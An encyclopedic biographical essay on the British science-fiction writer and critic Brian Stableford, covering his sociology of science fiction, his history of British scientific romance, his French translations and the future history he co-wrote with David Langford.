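# Brian Stableford: science-fiction author, critic, translator and futurologist

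## From biology at York to sociology at Reading and full-time writing

Brian Stableford (25 July 1948 – 24 February 2024) was a British science-fiction author, critic, translator and futurologist (someone who speculates systematically about how society and technology may develop). He trained as a biologist, took a doctorate in sociology and taught sociology at the University of Reading for eleven years before leaving to write full-time. His best-known fiction includes the space adventures he wrote in the 1970s, *The Empire of Fear* (1988), in which vampires rule the world, and six novels about a future in which people no longer age. Scholars know him for *Scientific Romance in Britain 1890–1950* (1985), a history of the older, mainly British tradition of speculative fiction associated with H. G. Wells, and for his English translations of several hundred early French works. He returned most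 often to biotechnology, in both his stories and his forecasts.

### A first sale at sixteen

Stableford came from Shipley in Yorkshire and started writing science fiction when he was about nine. He said in Björklind's *Interview with Brian Stableford* that he read nothing but science fiction for five or six years in his teens, at ten or twelve books a week. The interview is a transcript of an on-stage conversation at the 1991 ConFuse convention in Linköping, Sweden. In 1965, aged sixteen, he sold a story called "Beyond Time's Aegis" to the magazine *Science Fantasy*. He had written it with a schoolfriend, Craig Mackintosh, and they combined their first names as the byline "Brian Craig".

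He later called it a terrible story and could not say why the editor had bought it. The payment looked like easy money to a schoolboy, but he wrote about fifty stories in his first five years and sold only four. The first under his own name, "The Man Who Came Back", appeared in *SF Impulse* in 1966, according to World Fantasy 2025's *Obituary*. Fancyclopedia's *Brian Stableford* records that he joined the British Science Fiction Association in 1964, as member number 500, and published an amateur magazine, *Proteus*, with Tom Jones.

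Stableford took his biology degree at the University of York in 1969, and his first novel, *Cradle of the Sun*, came out the same year. He wrote his early books quickly. In Ansible's *Six and a Half Things You Didn't Know About Brian Stableford*, a comic portrait by David Langford, his neighbour and collaborator on several books, Stableford explains that an editor told him to jot down the plots of the *Iliad* and the *Odyssey* with spaceships added, and that the result sold as a trilogy. Speaking more analytically in Linköping, he said that someone who starts that young has nothing to write about except what he has read, and that biology, above all evolutionary theory, eventually gave him ideas of his own.

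### An accidental sociologist

After his degree Stableford did some research in population dynamics, the study of how populations grow and shrink. He then went to York's sociology department intending to become a demographer. His intended supervisor, reputedly the world's leading expert on contraceptive methods, left for the London Rubber Company, the maker of Durex condoms. Without a supervisor, Stableford decided that he might as well do the sociology of something he knew about, and Andy Tudor took over as his supervisor. He did the research from 1972 to 1978, while also publishing at least a dozen novels, and received his doctorate in 1979.

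In his thesis, *The Sociology of Science Fiction* (1978), Stableford sought to explain why science fiction exists and why it has its particular preoccupations. He left judgments of its quality to others. He began by criticising how sociologists had usually studied literature. Lucien Goldmann, the most prestigious of them, held that a great work gives coherent form to the outlook of a social class, and he set aside as "accidental" whatever did not fit. Stableford objected that scholars using this method find only what they expect and have to exclude nearly everything that people read. He proposed instead to treat literature as a medium of communication and ask what its readers use it for.

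He took his answer from two earlier writers, H. D. Duncan, who had sorted literature into three kinds of social use, and Gerhardt Wiebe, whose paper on broadcasting supplied the labels:

- **Directive** communication leaves something lasting behind, whether new information or a changed attitude.
- **Maintenance** communication supports what the reader already believes. Most moral tales do this, since their readers recognise the moral and enjoy the confirmation.
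- **Restorative** communication gives relief from the strain of adapting and conforming. The everyday word is escapism.

Maintenance and restorative reading are disposable, in that the experience matters only while it lasts. One book can serve all three purposes, even for one reader at one sitting. Stableford found some support for this in Herta Herzog's hundred interviews with fans of radio soap operas in the early 1940s, who got emotional release, wishful thinking and practical advice from the same serials. He also cited Peter Mann's survey of some 2,800 readers of Mills & Boon romances, most of whom readily called their reading escapist. Critics who feared that popular fiction would corrupt its audience had assumed that people take escapist stories as information about the real world, but Stableford noticed that none of these critics ever reported having been corrupted themselves.

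Science fiction suited the inquiry because its readers had written so much about it. The American magazines had printed their letters since the 1920s, and fans had argued in amateur magazines about what the genre was for. Stableford used this material, along with editors' manifestos, to work out what readers wanted. He then followed four themes (machines, aliens, future societies and superhumans) through many stories, giving priority to those that readers had remembered, reprinted or honoured with awards. He did no formal counting, arguing that nobody can describe such trends without interpreting them. He was also writing in the field he studied. Some of his sales figures come from his own royalty statements, and in a note on stories that portray hive-minds favourably he lists his novel *The City of the Sun*, adding that he wrote it with the pattern in mind.

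Stableford found a break in the 1940s. In most pre-war stories, the hero gets out of trouble by inventing something. After the atomic bomb, writers abruptly became gloomier about machines and the society of the near future. The treatment of aliens and superhumans changed more gradually. Aliens, once mostly enemies, became beings whom humans might understand or even envy, and superhumans, once menaces or doomed outsiders, became heroes. Plots ended less often with a device and more often with a change of mind or a spiritual transformation. Stableford took all four trends as signs of a loss of faith in modern people's ability to cope with the conditions of their lives.

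He distinguished the genre's effect on new readers from its effect on experienced ones. In newcomers' letters he found signs of a sudden shift of perspective, which he compared to the "gestalt switch" that the historian of science Thomas Kuhn described in scientists who change theories. The effect is directive, in that readers come to see humanity as small in a vast universe and each gadget as one step in a long effort to control the environment. He was much less sure that further reading does more than maintain this outlook and provide the usual escape. He proposed testing for the initial shift by following new readers for two or three years, or by comparing people steeped in the genre with a matched sample of non-readers. He did neither, and the letters are a weak substitute because they came from people the stories had already won over, while those who read one issue and were unimpressed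 had no reason to write.

He conceded that science fiction had one continuing directive effect on long-standing readers, which he called "affective aggression". Science-fiction writers had a poor record of prediction, and missed overpopulation and pollution until the public was already worried about both. But they then exaggerated those worries and pressed them on readers' feelings. He also thought that fictional "mechanical brains" had probably done much to shape general attitudes to computers.

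Defenders of the genre claimed much more. Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock* (1970), suggested that science fiction could train people to live with rapid change. Stableford found this plausible but gave two reasons for suspicion. Readers were deeply conservative about science fiction itself. They constantly complained that it had lost its "sense of wonder" and distrusted literary experiment. The genre also seemed to comfort alienated young people mainly by telling them they were right to feel different, which seemed unlikely to protect them against alienation. He left the issue undecided.

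Borgo Press published his thesis as a book, *The Sociology of Science Fiction* (1987), and in 2000 Stableford returned to the subject in *The Final Chapter of the Sociology of Science Fiction*, an article in the journal *Foundation*. Between the two, at ConFuse, he put his view more briefly and bluntly. He said he would like to say that reading science fiction makes people cleverer and better adapted to a fast-changing world, and he thought that in a sense it could. But people mostly bought "lightly disguised fantasy of a very stereotyped kind", which he thought was a pity. He had not expressed this regret in the thesis, where he insisted that people need all three kinds of communication and declined to rank them.

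Stableford's account of bookselling in the same interview suggests that readers were not solely to blame. He estimated that two chains, Waldenbooks and Dalton, then handled nearly half of all American book sales, mostly through small shops in shopping malls. The chains had learned from their computer records that a new title sold most of its copies within about eight days, after which it was more profitable to replace it. Publishers responded with numbered series, because shops might reorder the first three volumes when a fourth came out. If he was right, sales figures reflect what the chains would stock as well as what readers wanted, so they support the pessimistic half of his verdict less strongly than he thought.

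### Reading, and five years without fiction

Stableford lectured in sociology at Reading from 1977 to 1988. *Stableford, Brian 1948–* also lists an earlier spell there in 1976. Once he had tenure, he finished the novels he was under contract to write, and in 1981 he stopped writing fiction to concentrate, at least for a while, on an academic career. He told Cheryl Morgan in an interview for the online magazine *Strange Horizons* that he wrote three academic books, of which one appeared, and that its publisher then dropped a fourth when the publisher's American partner pulled out.

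The SF Encyclopedia's *Stableford, Brian M* puts his break from fiction after a trilogy he completed in 1990. His own dating is easier to believe, since he published novels in 1988, 1990, 1991 and 1992. A few of his books did come out in 1982 and 1983, but these were presumably the last of his contracted work.

He kept writing for money throughout these years, producing articles for reference books and texts for book packagers, firms that devise an illustrated book, commission the words and sell the finished product to publishers. One such commission was *The Third Millennium* (1985), a history of the next thousand years that he wrote with Langford. Reference work had been plentiful since the 1970s, when American universities took up science fiction as a subject and found few handbooks and hardly anyone qualified to write them. Stableford had the knowledge and a large private library. He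 told the ConFuse audience that the trade was "slightly perverse", because the skill lay in using as few words as possible but publishers paid by the word. But facts change slowly, so with luck he could sell the same article six, seven or eight times.

When his academic books had no success, he returned to fiction in 1986. He most wanted to write ironic stories about genetic engineers, but no publisher bought the novel of this kind that he outlined in 1987, even though British publishing was enjoying one of its rare booms. Publishers wanted something with more obvious appeal, and he accepted a commission to expand a short story about vampires into *The Empire of Fear*. The novel's commercial success, together with unusually well-paid work for Games Workshop, allowed him to resign from Reading in 1988.

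Games Workshop, the company behind the fantasy war game *Warhammer*, was then commissioning novels and stories set in the worlds of its games. It had hired David Pringle as editor, and he phoned his friends in British science fiction and promised them good money. Stableford revived "Brian Craig", the pseudonym he had shared with Mackintosh, for *Zaragoz* (1989), *Plague Daemon* (1990) and *Storm Warriors* (1991). The company kept the copyright and altered his final texts, which annoyed him, but he said he enjoyed the work. He used another pseudonym, Francis Amery, for translations of the French Decadent writers Jean Lorrain and Rémy de Gourmont.

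The resignation cost him a salary and a pension. Asked at ConFuse whom he wrote for, he apologised for sounding cynical and said that he wrote for the money. But he added that he could no longer write the straight imitations he had managed at seventeen, because a story without some twist to interest him went dead while he was writing it. This explains a good deal about the later books. He still taught creative writing until 1995, and then lectured part-time at the University of the West of England for a year.

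### Working habits and the size of the output

Stableford kept going by switching between fiction and non-fiction. After a few weeks of inventing things, he found non-fiction a relief because he only had to find the facts and write them down. After three weeks of taking books off shelves and condensing them, he longed to make something up again. He also wrote very fast. Langford reported that Stableford would dash off 30,000 words of polished final copy while his collaborator was still staring at the heading "Chapter One".

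In *Brian Stableford Obituary*, Edward James remembers spending a Christmas Day with Stableford in the 1990s and asking why he was gloomier than usual. Stableford was worried that he might miss his calendar-year target of a million words of published or publishable prose, an average of more than 2,700 a day. James says Stableford usually reached it.

Counts of Stableford's output vary. James gives around 80 novels and well over 200 translations, while Fancyclopedia gives over 100 novels and 28 collections of stories. For the translations alone, the SF Encyclopedia gives about 100 volumes, while Rich Horton, in Black Gate's *Brian Stableford, July 25, 1948*, cites a count of 378 by Phil Stephenson-Payne. The translation figures differ partly because Horton's covers stories as well as novels, and a single volume often holds several works. The novels are also hard to count because Stableford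 often expanded a short story into a novella and the novella into a book, or revised an old novel and reissued it under a new title.

Stableford kept up his pace as he aged. In *Brian Stableford*, Morgan notes that the list of works eligible in the final year of the Science Fiction and Fantasy Translation Awards included more than forty novels and many short stories that Stableford had translated into English. His eyesight was failing at the time.

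## Critic, historian and translator of early science fiction

Stableford made his name as a critic in 1979 with a study of the American writer James Blish, according to the blog JURN. Scholars value him more for *Scientific Romance in Britain 1890–1950* (1985), published while he had set fiction aside for an academic career. In it he applied the sociological approach of his doctoral thesis to literary history. Writing it also made him curious about how the British books differed from French ones, and he eventually spent much of his working life pursuing that interest.

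### A separate British tradition

Stableford argued that British speculative fiction developed apart from American science fiction until about 1950, and he revived the "old-fashioned and rather quaint term" *scientific romance* to make the point. He defined a scientific romance as a story about something "glimpsed through a window of possibility" that science has opened. He also called it the romance of "the disenchanted universe", where new things come from scientists and inventors and evolution determines what lives in strange places. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *scientific romance* reproduces these passages alongside earlier uses of the term.

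The term "scientific romance" came into English largely through French books. Charles Dickens used it in 1866 to describe a French novel about an inhabitant of Mars, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Scientific Romance*, and in the 1870s it became attached to Jules Verne. Charles Howard Hinton used it as the title of a collection of essays and stories in 1886, and reviewers then applied it to the early novels of H. G. Wells. Wells usually called these books "fantastic and imaginative romances", but he accepted the term for an omnibus in 1933. The American edition was titled *Seven Famous Novels* because the term meant little in the United States. In 1985 Stableford credited Hinton with the first use, but he later wrote in SF in Translation's *Translating French Proto-SF* that English speakers had imported the term in the 1870s to describe Verne.

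Stableford thought a contemplative strain set the British books apart. The typical protagonist broods over long stretches of evolutionary time or listens to a mentor, and the narrator often watches while somebody more forceful acts. Few heroes set out to conquer a frontier. An inventor is more likely to blackmail the world into peace with a new weapon than to lead humanity to the stars. The American pulps (cheap fiction magazines) preferred space adventure and were much more cheerful about the future.

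According to a reader's review of his *Scientific Romance in Britain, 1890-1950* on LibraryThing, Stableford found American science fiction vigorous but not very serious about the real world, and British scientific romance serious but often dull. He did not conclude that the British books were better. He welcomed the merger of the two traditions after 1950 and thought that John Wyndham and John Christopher had combined them best.

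He attributed the separation mainly to the book trade. Until about 1890, British publishers issued novels in three volumes for the upper classes, and poorer readers had penny dreadfuls. New magazines for the middle class then gave writers like Wells somewhere to sell speculative stories. In America such stories moved from dime novels into specialist pulps, whose contributors could concentrate on one genre. Britain had no equivalent, and authors such as Aldous Huxley and George Orwell wrote only one or two scientific romances among their other books. Stableford compared this to natural selection, with markets creating new species of story and new kinds of reader. He also found that about half of the twelve authors he treated at length were clergymen's sons.

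The trade explains why the two traditions could diverge, but not why the British one was so gloomy. Stableford attributed the gloom of the 1920s to the disillusion that followed the First World War. But Wells had been writing pessimistic romances since the 1890s, so the war can only have deepened an existing mood.

The most searching review was David Y. Hughes's *British "Scientific Romance"*, in *Science Fiction Studies*. Hughes found the idea of a separate British tradition an appealing corrective to histories that begin with the American pulps. But he objected that the argument requires comparing British fiction with American and perhaps continental fiction, whereas Stableford had surveyed only British books and called whatever he chose scientific romance. Hughes asked why *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde* was missing. He also complained that Stableford had divided the history into too many compartments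 and filled them with plot summaries, so that "the note cards get in the way of the view".

He was right about the definition, which doesn't distinguish the two traditions because plenty of American stories also concern things glimpsed through Stableford's window. The historical claim is stronger, though the separation was incomplete. The American magazine *Amazing Stories* printed work by Wells in each of its first 27 issues, and British readers could buy bundles of American pulps that had supposedly crossed the Atlantic as ballast.

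Hughes most admired the last eight pages, where Stableford argues that imaginative fiction widens people's thinking and helps them explore what they might do. Stableford had been much less sure of this in his thesis. The book won the Eaton Award, a prize for criticism. SF Encyclopedia's *Eaton Award* lists it for 1985 with Thomas D. Clareson's *Some Kind of Paradise*, a study of how American science fiction emerged.

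Three decades later Stableford enlarged the book into the four-volume *The New Atlantis* (2016). He now began with Francis Bacon, whose utopia supplied the title. Wildside Press' *New Atlantis, Volume 1* describes a prehistory of philosophical fictions, travellers' tales and utopias, and discusses writers who celebrated science, such as Erasmus Darwin, Percy Shelley and the chemist Humphry Davy. The middle volumes cover the genre's emergence and resurgence. The last follows its absorption into science fiction and adds a chronology of the major works, according to Wildside Press' *New Atlantis, Volume 4*. In this longer history, 1890 looks more like the point when a market appeared for something people had been writing for centuries than the start of the genre.

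### Two encyclopedias

Stableford was a contributing editor of the first two editions of *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, in 1979 and 1993. He worked with the critics Peter Nicholls, who founded it, and John Clute. Clute recalled in Amazing Stories' *David Langford and John Clute on The SF Encylopedia* that in 1979 they were trying to set up a "playing field" on which people could discuss a very broad definition of science fiction. Stableford wrote 182,000 words for the encyclopedia in all.

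The encyclopedia is now online, and its editors keep revising it. Initials at the foot of an entry show who worked on it, but not who wrote which sentence. Stableford's initials come first under several entries on artificial beings, followed by those of Clute, David Langford or both. He stopped writing entries some years before his death, and the editors updated SF Encyclopedia's *Robots* as late as December 2025, so that entry's remarks on recent films are unlikely to be his.

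The outline of that entry matches his thesis. Early pulp writers had mixed feelings about robots, grew fond of them in the late 1930s, and became suspicious again after the atomic bomb. Isaac Asimov said he devised his Laws of Robotics, which forbid robots to harm people, in response to a widespread "Frankenstein complex". Stableford and his co-authors found little sign of one in the magazines of the time; in one 1938 story, a man marries his robot.

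SF Encyclopedia's *Androids*, which carries the initials of Stableford and Clute, links fiction about artificial people to chemistry. Until the nineteenth century, most people believed that nobody could synthesise organic compounds. A writer who wanted an artificial person of flesh and blood therefore had to use magic or, like Mary Shelley in *Frankenstein*, have somebody assemble one from parts. Chemists then showed that they could synthesise organic compounds, and the Czech playwright Karel Čapek later wrote *R.U.R.* (1920), in which workers are grown in vats. He called them robots, though most science-fiction readers would now call them androids.

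In SF Encyclopedia's *Computers*, Stableford and Langford describe writers struggling to keep up with engineers. Most authors who noticed the first electronic computers in the 1940s failed to foresee the microprocessor, and John Wyndham still imagined programs on punched cards in 2044. Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (1946) was the great exception, and depicted networked home computers and some of the social trouble they cause.

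Stableford wrote *Science Fact and Science Fiction* (2006) alone. The encyclopedia has about 300 entries and 460,000 words, plus a very long index, and cost $165. It starts from the science and examines what writers made of it, reversing the approach of *The Science in Science Fiction* (1982), which he wrote with two co-authors. Cindy Stewart Kaag's review expressed surprise that readers had waited so long for a really good reference book of this kind. The critic Joan Gordon also admired it, but noticed that Ursula K. Le Guin was the only woman with her own entry and that Marie Curie had none.

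In a Leiden doctoral thesis, *From monsters to mediators*, Siglé (2021) quotes several of Stableford's definitions, which trace how words moved into and out of fiction. "Robot" began on the stage as a word for forced labour, and people later applied it to machines that replaced workers on production lines. "Android" goes back to rumours that alchemists had tried to make miniature humans, and science-fiction writers adopted it for artificial people with synthetic flesh. Stableford warned that nobody used the word consistently. Siglé went further and concluded that such labels reveal little about what a character does in a story, since the killer in the *Terminator* films fits "robot", "android" and "cyborg" equally well.

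Sahdi (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reposted what appears to be Stableford's encyclopedia entry on the subject, without naming its author or the book. If it is his, it is a good example of his method. The writer connects the sinister automata of nineteenth-century fantasy with the clockwork figures of the French engineer Jacques de Vaucanson. The assumption that intelligence depends on brain size led to the "giant brains" of the 1930s and to a 1949 Clifford Simak story about an artificial brain that covers a planet but still lacks the power its builders wanted. After the Second World War, when people learned of the computers built for it, writers imagined vast machines with a military love of order. As real computers improved, writers began to suppose that a machine would become conscious once it had enough computing power.

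According to the entry, writers kept modelling machine minds on bigger versions of the hardware of their day. Its author adds that by the end of the twentieth century, few of them still supposed that machines would always lack some essential human quality, and most assumed that the future would soon belong to artificial intelligences. The author does not say whether they were right, but does criticise the Turing test, which counts a machine as intelligent if people cannot tell its conversation from a human's. In the author's view, the success of programs that specialised in mimicry suggested that the test was "far too easy".

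In 1999 the Science Fiction Research Association gave Stableford its Pilgrim Award for lifetime contributions to scholarship. Clute had received it five years earlier, according to the Science Fiction Awards Database's *Pilgrim Award*. Stableford's award came before *Science Fact and Science Fiction*, so it recognised the 1985 history, the essays and the work on the first encyclopedia. The database also lists a Distinguished Scholarship award to Stableford from the International Association for the Fantastic in the Arts.

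Clute and David Pringle, who wrote the SF Encyclopedia article on Stableford, called his productivity "great and sometimes indiscriminate" and thought some of his many collected essays routine. But they said this should not obscure his achievement in *Science Fact and Science Fiction* and his novels about a future without ageing. They judged that these works together made the most sustained argument yet about science fiction and the sciences. Both men had worked with Stableford, which makes their praise a little less surprising and their criticism more significant.

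Stableford planned a companion volume on folklore and fantastic literature, but the publisher closed its reference department. He told Taliesin (2015), in *Taliesin Meets… …Brian Stableford*, that the market for reference books had collapsed "virtually overnight", which cost him a substantial part of his income. He blamed Wikipedia, which was free, though he considered it sketchy and unreliable. By then he had a pension and could write what he liked, and he was translating French fiction almost full-time.

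### Learning French with a dictionary

Stableford's interest in French writers began in 1972, when he was starting his doctoral research and bought Pierre Versins's new French encyclopedia of science fiction. There he first came across Maurice Renard and J.-H. Rosny the Elder, two early twentieth-century authors who had written stories like Wells's. He did not start translating them for many years.

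Stableford began translating by accident. The small press Dedalus asked him to take over *The Dedalus Book of Decadence* after its original editor let the owner down, and he agreed before realising that he could not afford to pay a translator for the French pieces. He told Theaker's Quarterly (2011) that he had an O level in French, the exam British pupils then took at about sixteen, and had wondered how hard translating could be, but it turned out to be "quite hard". He taught himself with a dictionary and found the work a cross between writing and doing crossword puzzles.

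After Stableford fell out with the owner of Dedalus, he came across a small Californian publisher online, Black Coat Press, run by Jean-Marc Lofficier. He offered it a vampire novel by Paul Féval, a nineteenth-century writer of newspaper serials. Lofficier wanted Féval's crime fiction and Stableford preferred the supernatural books, so they agreed that Stableford would translate whatever Lofficier wanted if Lofficier would publish whatever Stableford wanted.

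This arrangement let him plan on a much larger scale. He set out to translate every classic of French scientific romance that had no English version and was out of copyright, or soon would be. Copyright lasted for seventy years after an author's death, so he kept track of when it would expire. Renard, for example, had died in November 1939, and Black Coat published five volumes of his work in 2010. By March of that year it had published 37 of Stableford's translations, and he hoped to add between twelve and twenty a year if his eyesight held. He later put his total at more than 250 volumes.

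When translating, Stableford tried to stay as close to the original as fluent English allowed. He compared the work to driving with a satnav, which chooses the route but leaves the driver to steer and change gear. He looked up anything in a text that he didn't understand and often added a footnote, though he admitted that he might overdo these.

Black Coat's covers nevertheless credit the books as "adapted by Brian Stableford". Stableford always typed "translated by", and Lofficier always changed it, presumably to suit his house style. Lofficier rewrote his own translations and sometimes urged Stableford to do the same, but Stableford thought this "a futile deception". The wording misled his interviewer at Theaker's Quarterly, who had at first expected updated versions of the stories. The SF Encyclopedia's editors complain that academics have used the word "adapted" as a reason to sideline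 the translations, but they give no examples, so it is hard to tell how often this has happened. Still, a scholar who needs a reliable text has good reason to avoid an adaptation, and nothing in the cover credit shows that these are translations.

In 2011 the jury of the Science Fiction and Fantasy Translation Awards gave Stableford a special award for his translations, which it called "complete and faithful" (Lowe, 2011, *2011 Science Fiction & Fantasy Translation Awards*). Seventeen of the books nominated for that year's long-form prize were his. Another translator, Edward Gauvin, won the prize, but the jury found nothing comparable to Stableford's project in the history of the field. Many of the books Stableford translated had become almost impossible to find even in French.

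Publishers Weekly's *Decadence and Symbolism*, a review of his anthology of 86 pieces by 61 French writers, is less favourable. The reviewer regretted his "limitations as a translator", particularly with the more accomplished authors. The two verdicts are compatible, because a faithful translation can convey the ideas and plot of a scientific romance well enough, but Decadent and Symbolist writers depend far more on style, which is harder to translate.

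### The case for French speculative fiction

Stableford thought that French writers had pursued philosophical questions more often and more intensely than their British and American counterparts. He traced this to the *contes philosophiques*, the philosophical tales of the eighteenth century, and to a lasting French reverence for philosophers. An occult revival with close ties to literature added stranger metaphysics. Gaston de Pawlowski, for instance, treated the fourth dimension as a dimension of mind and art, unlike Wells before him. Stableford believed that French authors also took style more seriously because many belonged to movements such as Romanticism, Symbolism and Surrealism. Late nineteenth-century France also had a thriving tradition of anarchist utopias, which barely existed in English.

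He especially enjoyed finding authors he had never heard of. One was Henri Austruy, whose story "The Olotelepan" (1925) describes the social effects of a mobile phone invented during the First World War. Renard and Rosny had both given up because they despaired of finding an audience, and he called their work "pretty much a study in frustration", though it included some masterpieces. English-speaking readers will struggle to check his larger claim about the French, because he chose so many of the books they can read.

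Stableford used the research for these translations in *The Plurality of Imaginary Worlds* (Black Coat Press, 2016), a history of the *roman scientifique*, the French counterpart of scientific romance, covering more than 300 works from 1657 to 1939. According to the book, French writers first used the phrase in the later eighteenth century to dismiss scientific ideas as fantasy. Stableford follows the fiction through imaginary voyages, the Enlightenment, the revolutions and Verne to the aftermath of the First World War, and compares it with developments in Britain and America. Hughes had asked for such a comparison in his review of the 1985 book. Stableford concluded that the three traditions developed separately for more than a century, with only slight overlaps before 1926, and had still not completely merged by the end of the twentieth century.

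## Writing the history of the next thousand years

Stableford wrote his books about the future, like much of his reference work, on commission from book packagers. For one of these firms, he, Peter Nicholls and David Langford produced *The Science in Science Fiction* (1982), which examines the science behind ideas from stories. In *A Load of Crystal Balls*, a comic talk at the 1985 Novacon convention, Langford complained that the packager had made well over £100,000 from the book while the royalty statements showed nothing owing to its authors. According to Langford, Nicholls took legal advice and learned that the firm was safe because the three writers could not afford to sue.

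Stableford and Langford later wrote *The Third Millennium* (1985) for a different packager. It is a future history of the years 2000 to 3000, told as if by historians living at the end of that period.

### Three commissions for 1984

In 1983 several London book packagers had the idea of selling books about the future in 1984, the year George Orwell had made famous. David Reynolds of Shuckburgh Reynolds asked Stableford to help him propose an illustrated history of the next hundred years. Stableford told Morgan that he had suggested a thousand years instead, because it would be more interesting. One potential publisher then complained that Stableford lacked the education to cover the physical sciences, so Langford, a physicist, joined the project.

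Stableford covered the sociology, biology, politics, economics and philosophy of the millennium, and Langford covered its physics and technology. Ansible's *The Third Millennium* accordingly describes the book as Stableford's work, with chapters by Langford. But Langford also added light relief to Stableford's chapters at the packager's request, so a passage's subject only roughly indicates who wrote it.

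Reynolds cut about 25,000 words from the typescript. According to Stableford, he removed everything that bore "the faintest resemblance to an explanation" and then demanded 23 extra "jokes" from Langford to fill the space. The firm also chose the pictures and wrote the captions without consulting either author, and some of the future history exists only to explain an illustration. The text described a feeble accident at a fusion reactor, for example, but the artist had airbrushed in an enormous fireball. Langford had about three minutes before the final changes went to the printers in Italy, so he dictated a caption over the telephone that identified the fireball as propaganda circulated by an anti-nuclear group in 2091.

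Stableford gave two different estimates of the damage. He told Morgan that his later career might look like an "absurdly stubborn" attempt to put those "murdered explanations" on record. But in his essay *Biotechnology and Speculative Fiction*, from about 1999, he judged that the underlying argument had survived "relatively unimpaired". Perhaps he meant that readers could still see what he believed, but not his reasons for believing it.

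Stableford worked on two other books for the same market. He wanted to call one of them *The Final Phase*, because he thought the era of genetic engineering would be the final phase of human evolution. The packager found his text not melodramatic enough and rewrote much of it. The book was published as *Future Man: Brave New World or Genetic Nightmare?* (1984), a title he strongly disliked. The painter hired to illustrate it had already dropped out, after a long phone call to Stableford explaining a conscientious objection to anything that might favour genetic engineering.

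The other was *The 2024 Report* (1984), for which Stableford ghost-wrote the chapters on biotechnology. The named author was the economic journalist Norman Macrae, but the SF Encyclopedia also credits Stableford with a part in it. A review in the London Review of Books called it a cheerful fantasy "conceived by a scientist, an economist and a computerman". In Macrae's future, the superpowers cooperate to fix the rest of the world's problems, an international bank transforms the poorer countries, and nation states slowly disappear. Stableford said that most of the changes to his chapters were made to fit Macrae's libertarian economics.

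### From catastrophe to lasting peace

Stableford and Langford agreed at the outset to be as optimistic as they could. This did not make the near future pleasant. They thought an ecological catastrophe inevitable, and wars with nuclear and biological weapons highly likely. Stableford's summary for Morgan goes from there to permanent peace in four steps:

1. The disasters convince people that somebody must manage the ecology of the whole planet.
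2. Sophisticated genetic engineering makes management on that scale feasible.
3. Genetic engineering also greatly lengthens human life. People who expect to be alive in several centuries have to plan for them, because they will suffer the consequences of planning badly.
4. Once global management is secure, lasting peace comes with it.

Stableford and Langford then supplied dates and incidents. According to the Kirkus review of *The Third Millennium*, Israel detonates a small nuclear device above the Libyan city of Sabha in 2011, the first nuclear strike since Nagasaki. Engineered plagues and more nuclear exchanges follow. Langford eventually grew bored and made a Brazilian attack on Argentina in 2079 the last nuclear exchange. Stableford responded by sinking Japan, and the packager worried about Japanese sales. In the book, the arms race peters out in the 22nd century.

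The recovery depends heavily on biology. The Los Angeles Times' *The Third Millenium* describes fusion power too cheap to meter, buildings made by cooperative bacteria, and a powerful United Nations funded at first by rents from farming on the high seas. Engineered organisms make protein by artificial photosynthesis. By 2485 there are merpeople with gills and flippers. By 3000 several human species live together peacefully and people have reached the stars. Some have become "emortals", who are free of ageing and disease but can still die violently.

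These dates don't fit well with the argument that longer lives make people plan and that planning brings peace. The arms race ends in the 22nd century, but the Los Angeles Times places the emortals in the last six hundred years of the story. Lifespans may have been growing before then, but Kirkus Reviews attributes the end of the arms race to "cool heads and a cold economy". If the reviewers described the book correctly, long life helps keep a peace that people have already made for other reasons.

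Long life is also unlikely to be enough. Someone who expects to live for centuries has good reason to want a habitable planet, but can still leave others to look after it. The fourth step needs the most support, since people who agree about the oceans could still fight about something else. Stableford called peace a corollary of ecological management, but any reasoning he had for this may have been lost with the 25,000 words.

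### Speculation, not prediction

An interviewer on Radio Oxford accused Stableford and Langford of wishful thinking. Langford joked that the world kept escaping destruction because they had a contract for nine more centuries. His serious answer was that nobody can fill a history up to the year 3000 unless civilisation gets through the first fifty years, because otherwise the other 950 would be a repetitive account of "eating bats". The two writers therefore had to assume survival to write the book, so it is not evidence that people will survive.

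After his experience with *Future Man*, Stableford was also determined to make *The Third Millennium* "as extravagantly Utopian" as possible, with biotechnology as the foundation of the good society at the end.

Stableford and Langford both insisted that they were speculating, not predicting. Langford claimed that they had repeated this to the packagers for hours on end. According to the jacket of the American edition, however, they believed that the next thousand years could be predicted. Radio interviewers opened the book at random and asked the two men whether they really expected the passage to come true.

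Professional forecasters had similar trouble. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Futures Studies*, the word "futurology" goes back to hopes of a discipline that could predict accurately, but after repeated failures, responsible practitioners turned to studying alternative futures instead. Some practise "normative forecasting", imagining a future they would like and working out what might lead to it. This fairly describes what Stableford and Langford did. But people who study alternatives generally set out several, while Stableford and Langford told a single story in the past tense with exact dates, so it is not surprising that interviewers took it for a prediction.

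Langford knew how predictions could go wrong. He made fun of trend-spotters who had extended the sales graphs of 1982 until every person and goldfish in Britain owned 38.61 home computers. He also mocked General Sir John Hackett, whose book about a third world war described the destruction of Birmingham on a date that had just passed. As precautions, Langford started his own history fifteen years in the future and hedged. The climate in *The Third Millennium* gets hotter at the beginning and colder at the end, so that the authors could hardly be wrong about both.

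### A suicidal robot and a legal person

Langford thought that people would build humanoid robots as soon as they could, even though the human shape is inefficient for most work. He borrowed from the novelist John Sladek the theory that people have a deep wish to create artificial people, and added that building them would be fun. *The Third Millennium* therefore includes a depressed humanoid robot who reads a lot of Dostoevsky and becomes suicidal. Langford also had his own version of Asimov's laws of robotics, in which a robot defends itself with lethal weapons because it is expensive, but he could not get it into the book.

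According to encyclopedia.lol's blog post *The Third Millennium*, people in the book build several "talking head" artificial intelligences before one is legally accepted as a person because it has been given a full body. The blogger thought this silly, but in his account the body does not make the machine any cleverer, so it presumably changes how people regard it.

It is unclear whether the depressed robot is the machine that wins its case. Langford was responsible for technology and Stableford for politics and philosophy, so it is also unclear which of them devised the legal episode, and neither should get sole credit for it.

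### How the early dates turned out

Nobody used a nuclear weapon in 2011. Libya did have a war that year, but it was a civil war in which NATO carried out air strikes. The Soviet Union, which the blogger says lasts for hundreds of years in the book, broke up in 1991, before the invented history begins. Langford had expected the Soviets to take offence at a different suggestion, that their version of Marxism would be the last great world religion and would die out like the others.

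Stableford and Langford could reasonably reply that they had never claimed to predict these things. Their argument depends on a catastrophe, but not on that particular one. Their neglect of computer networks, which the blogger also noticed, is more damaging. Murray Leinster included networks in his 1946 story, and Macrae made telecommunications one of the main forces in *The 2024 Report*, where people work remotely and governments lose power partly as a result. Stableford had contributed to that book at about the same time. Networks also matter to his argument, since managing a planet's ecology requires collecting measurements from all over it and getting a great many people to act on them.

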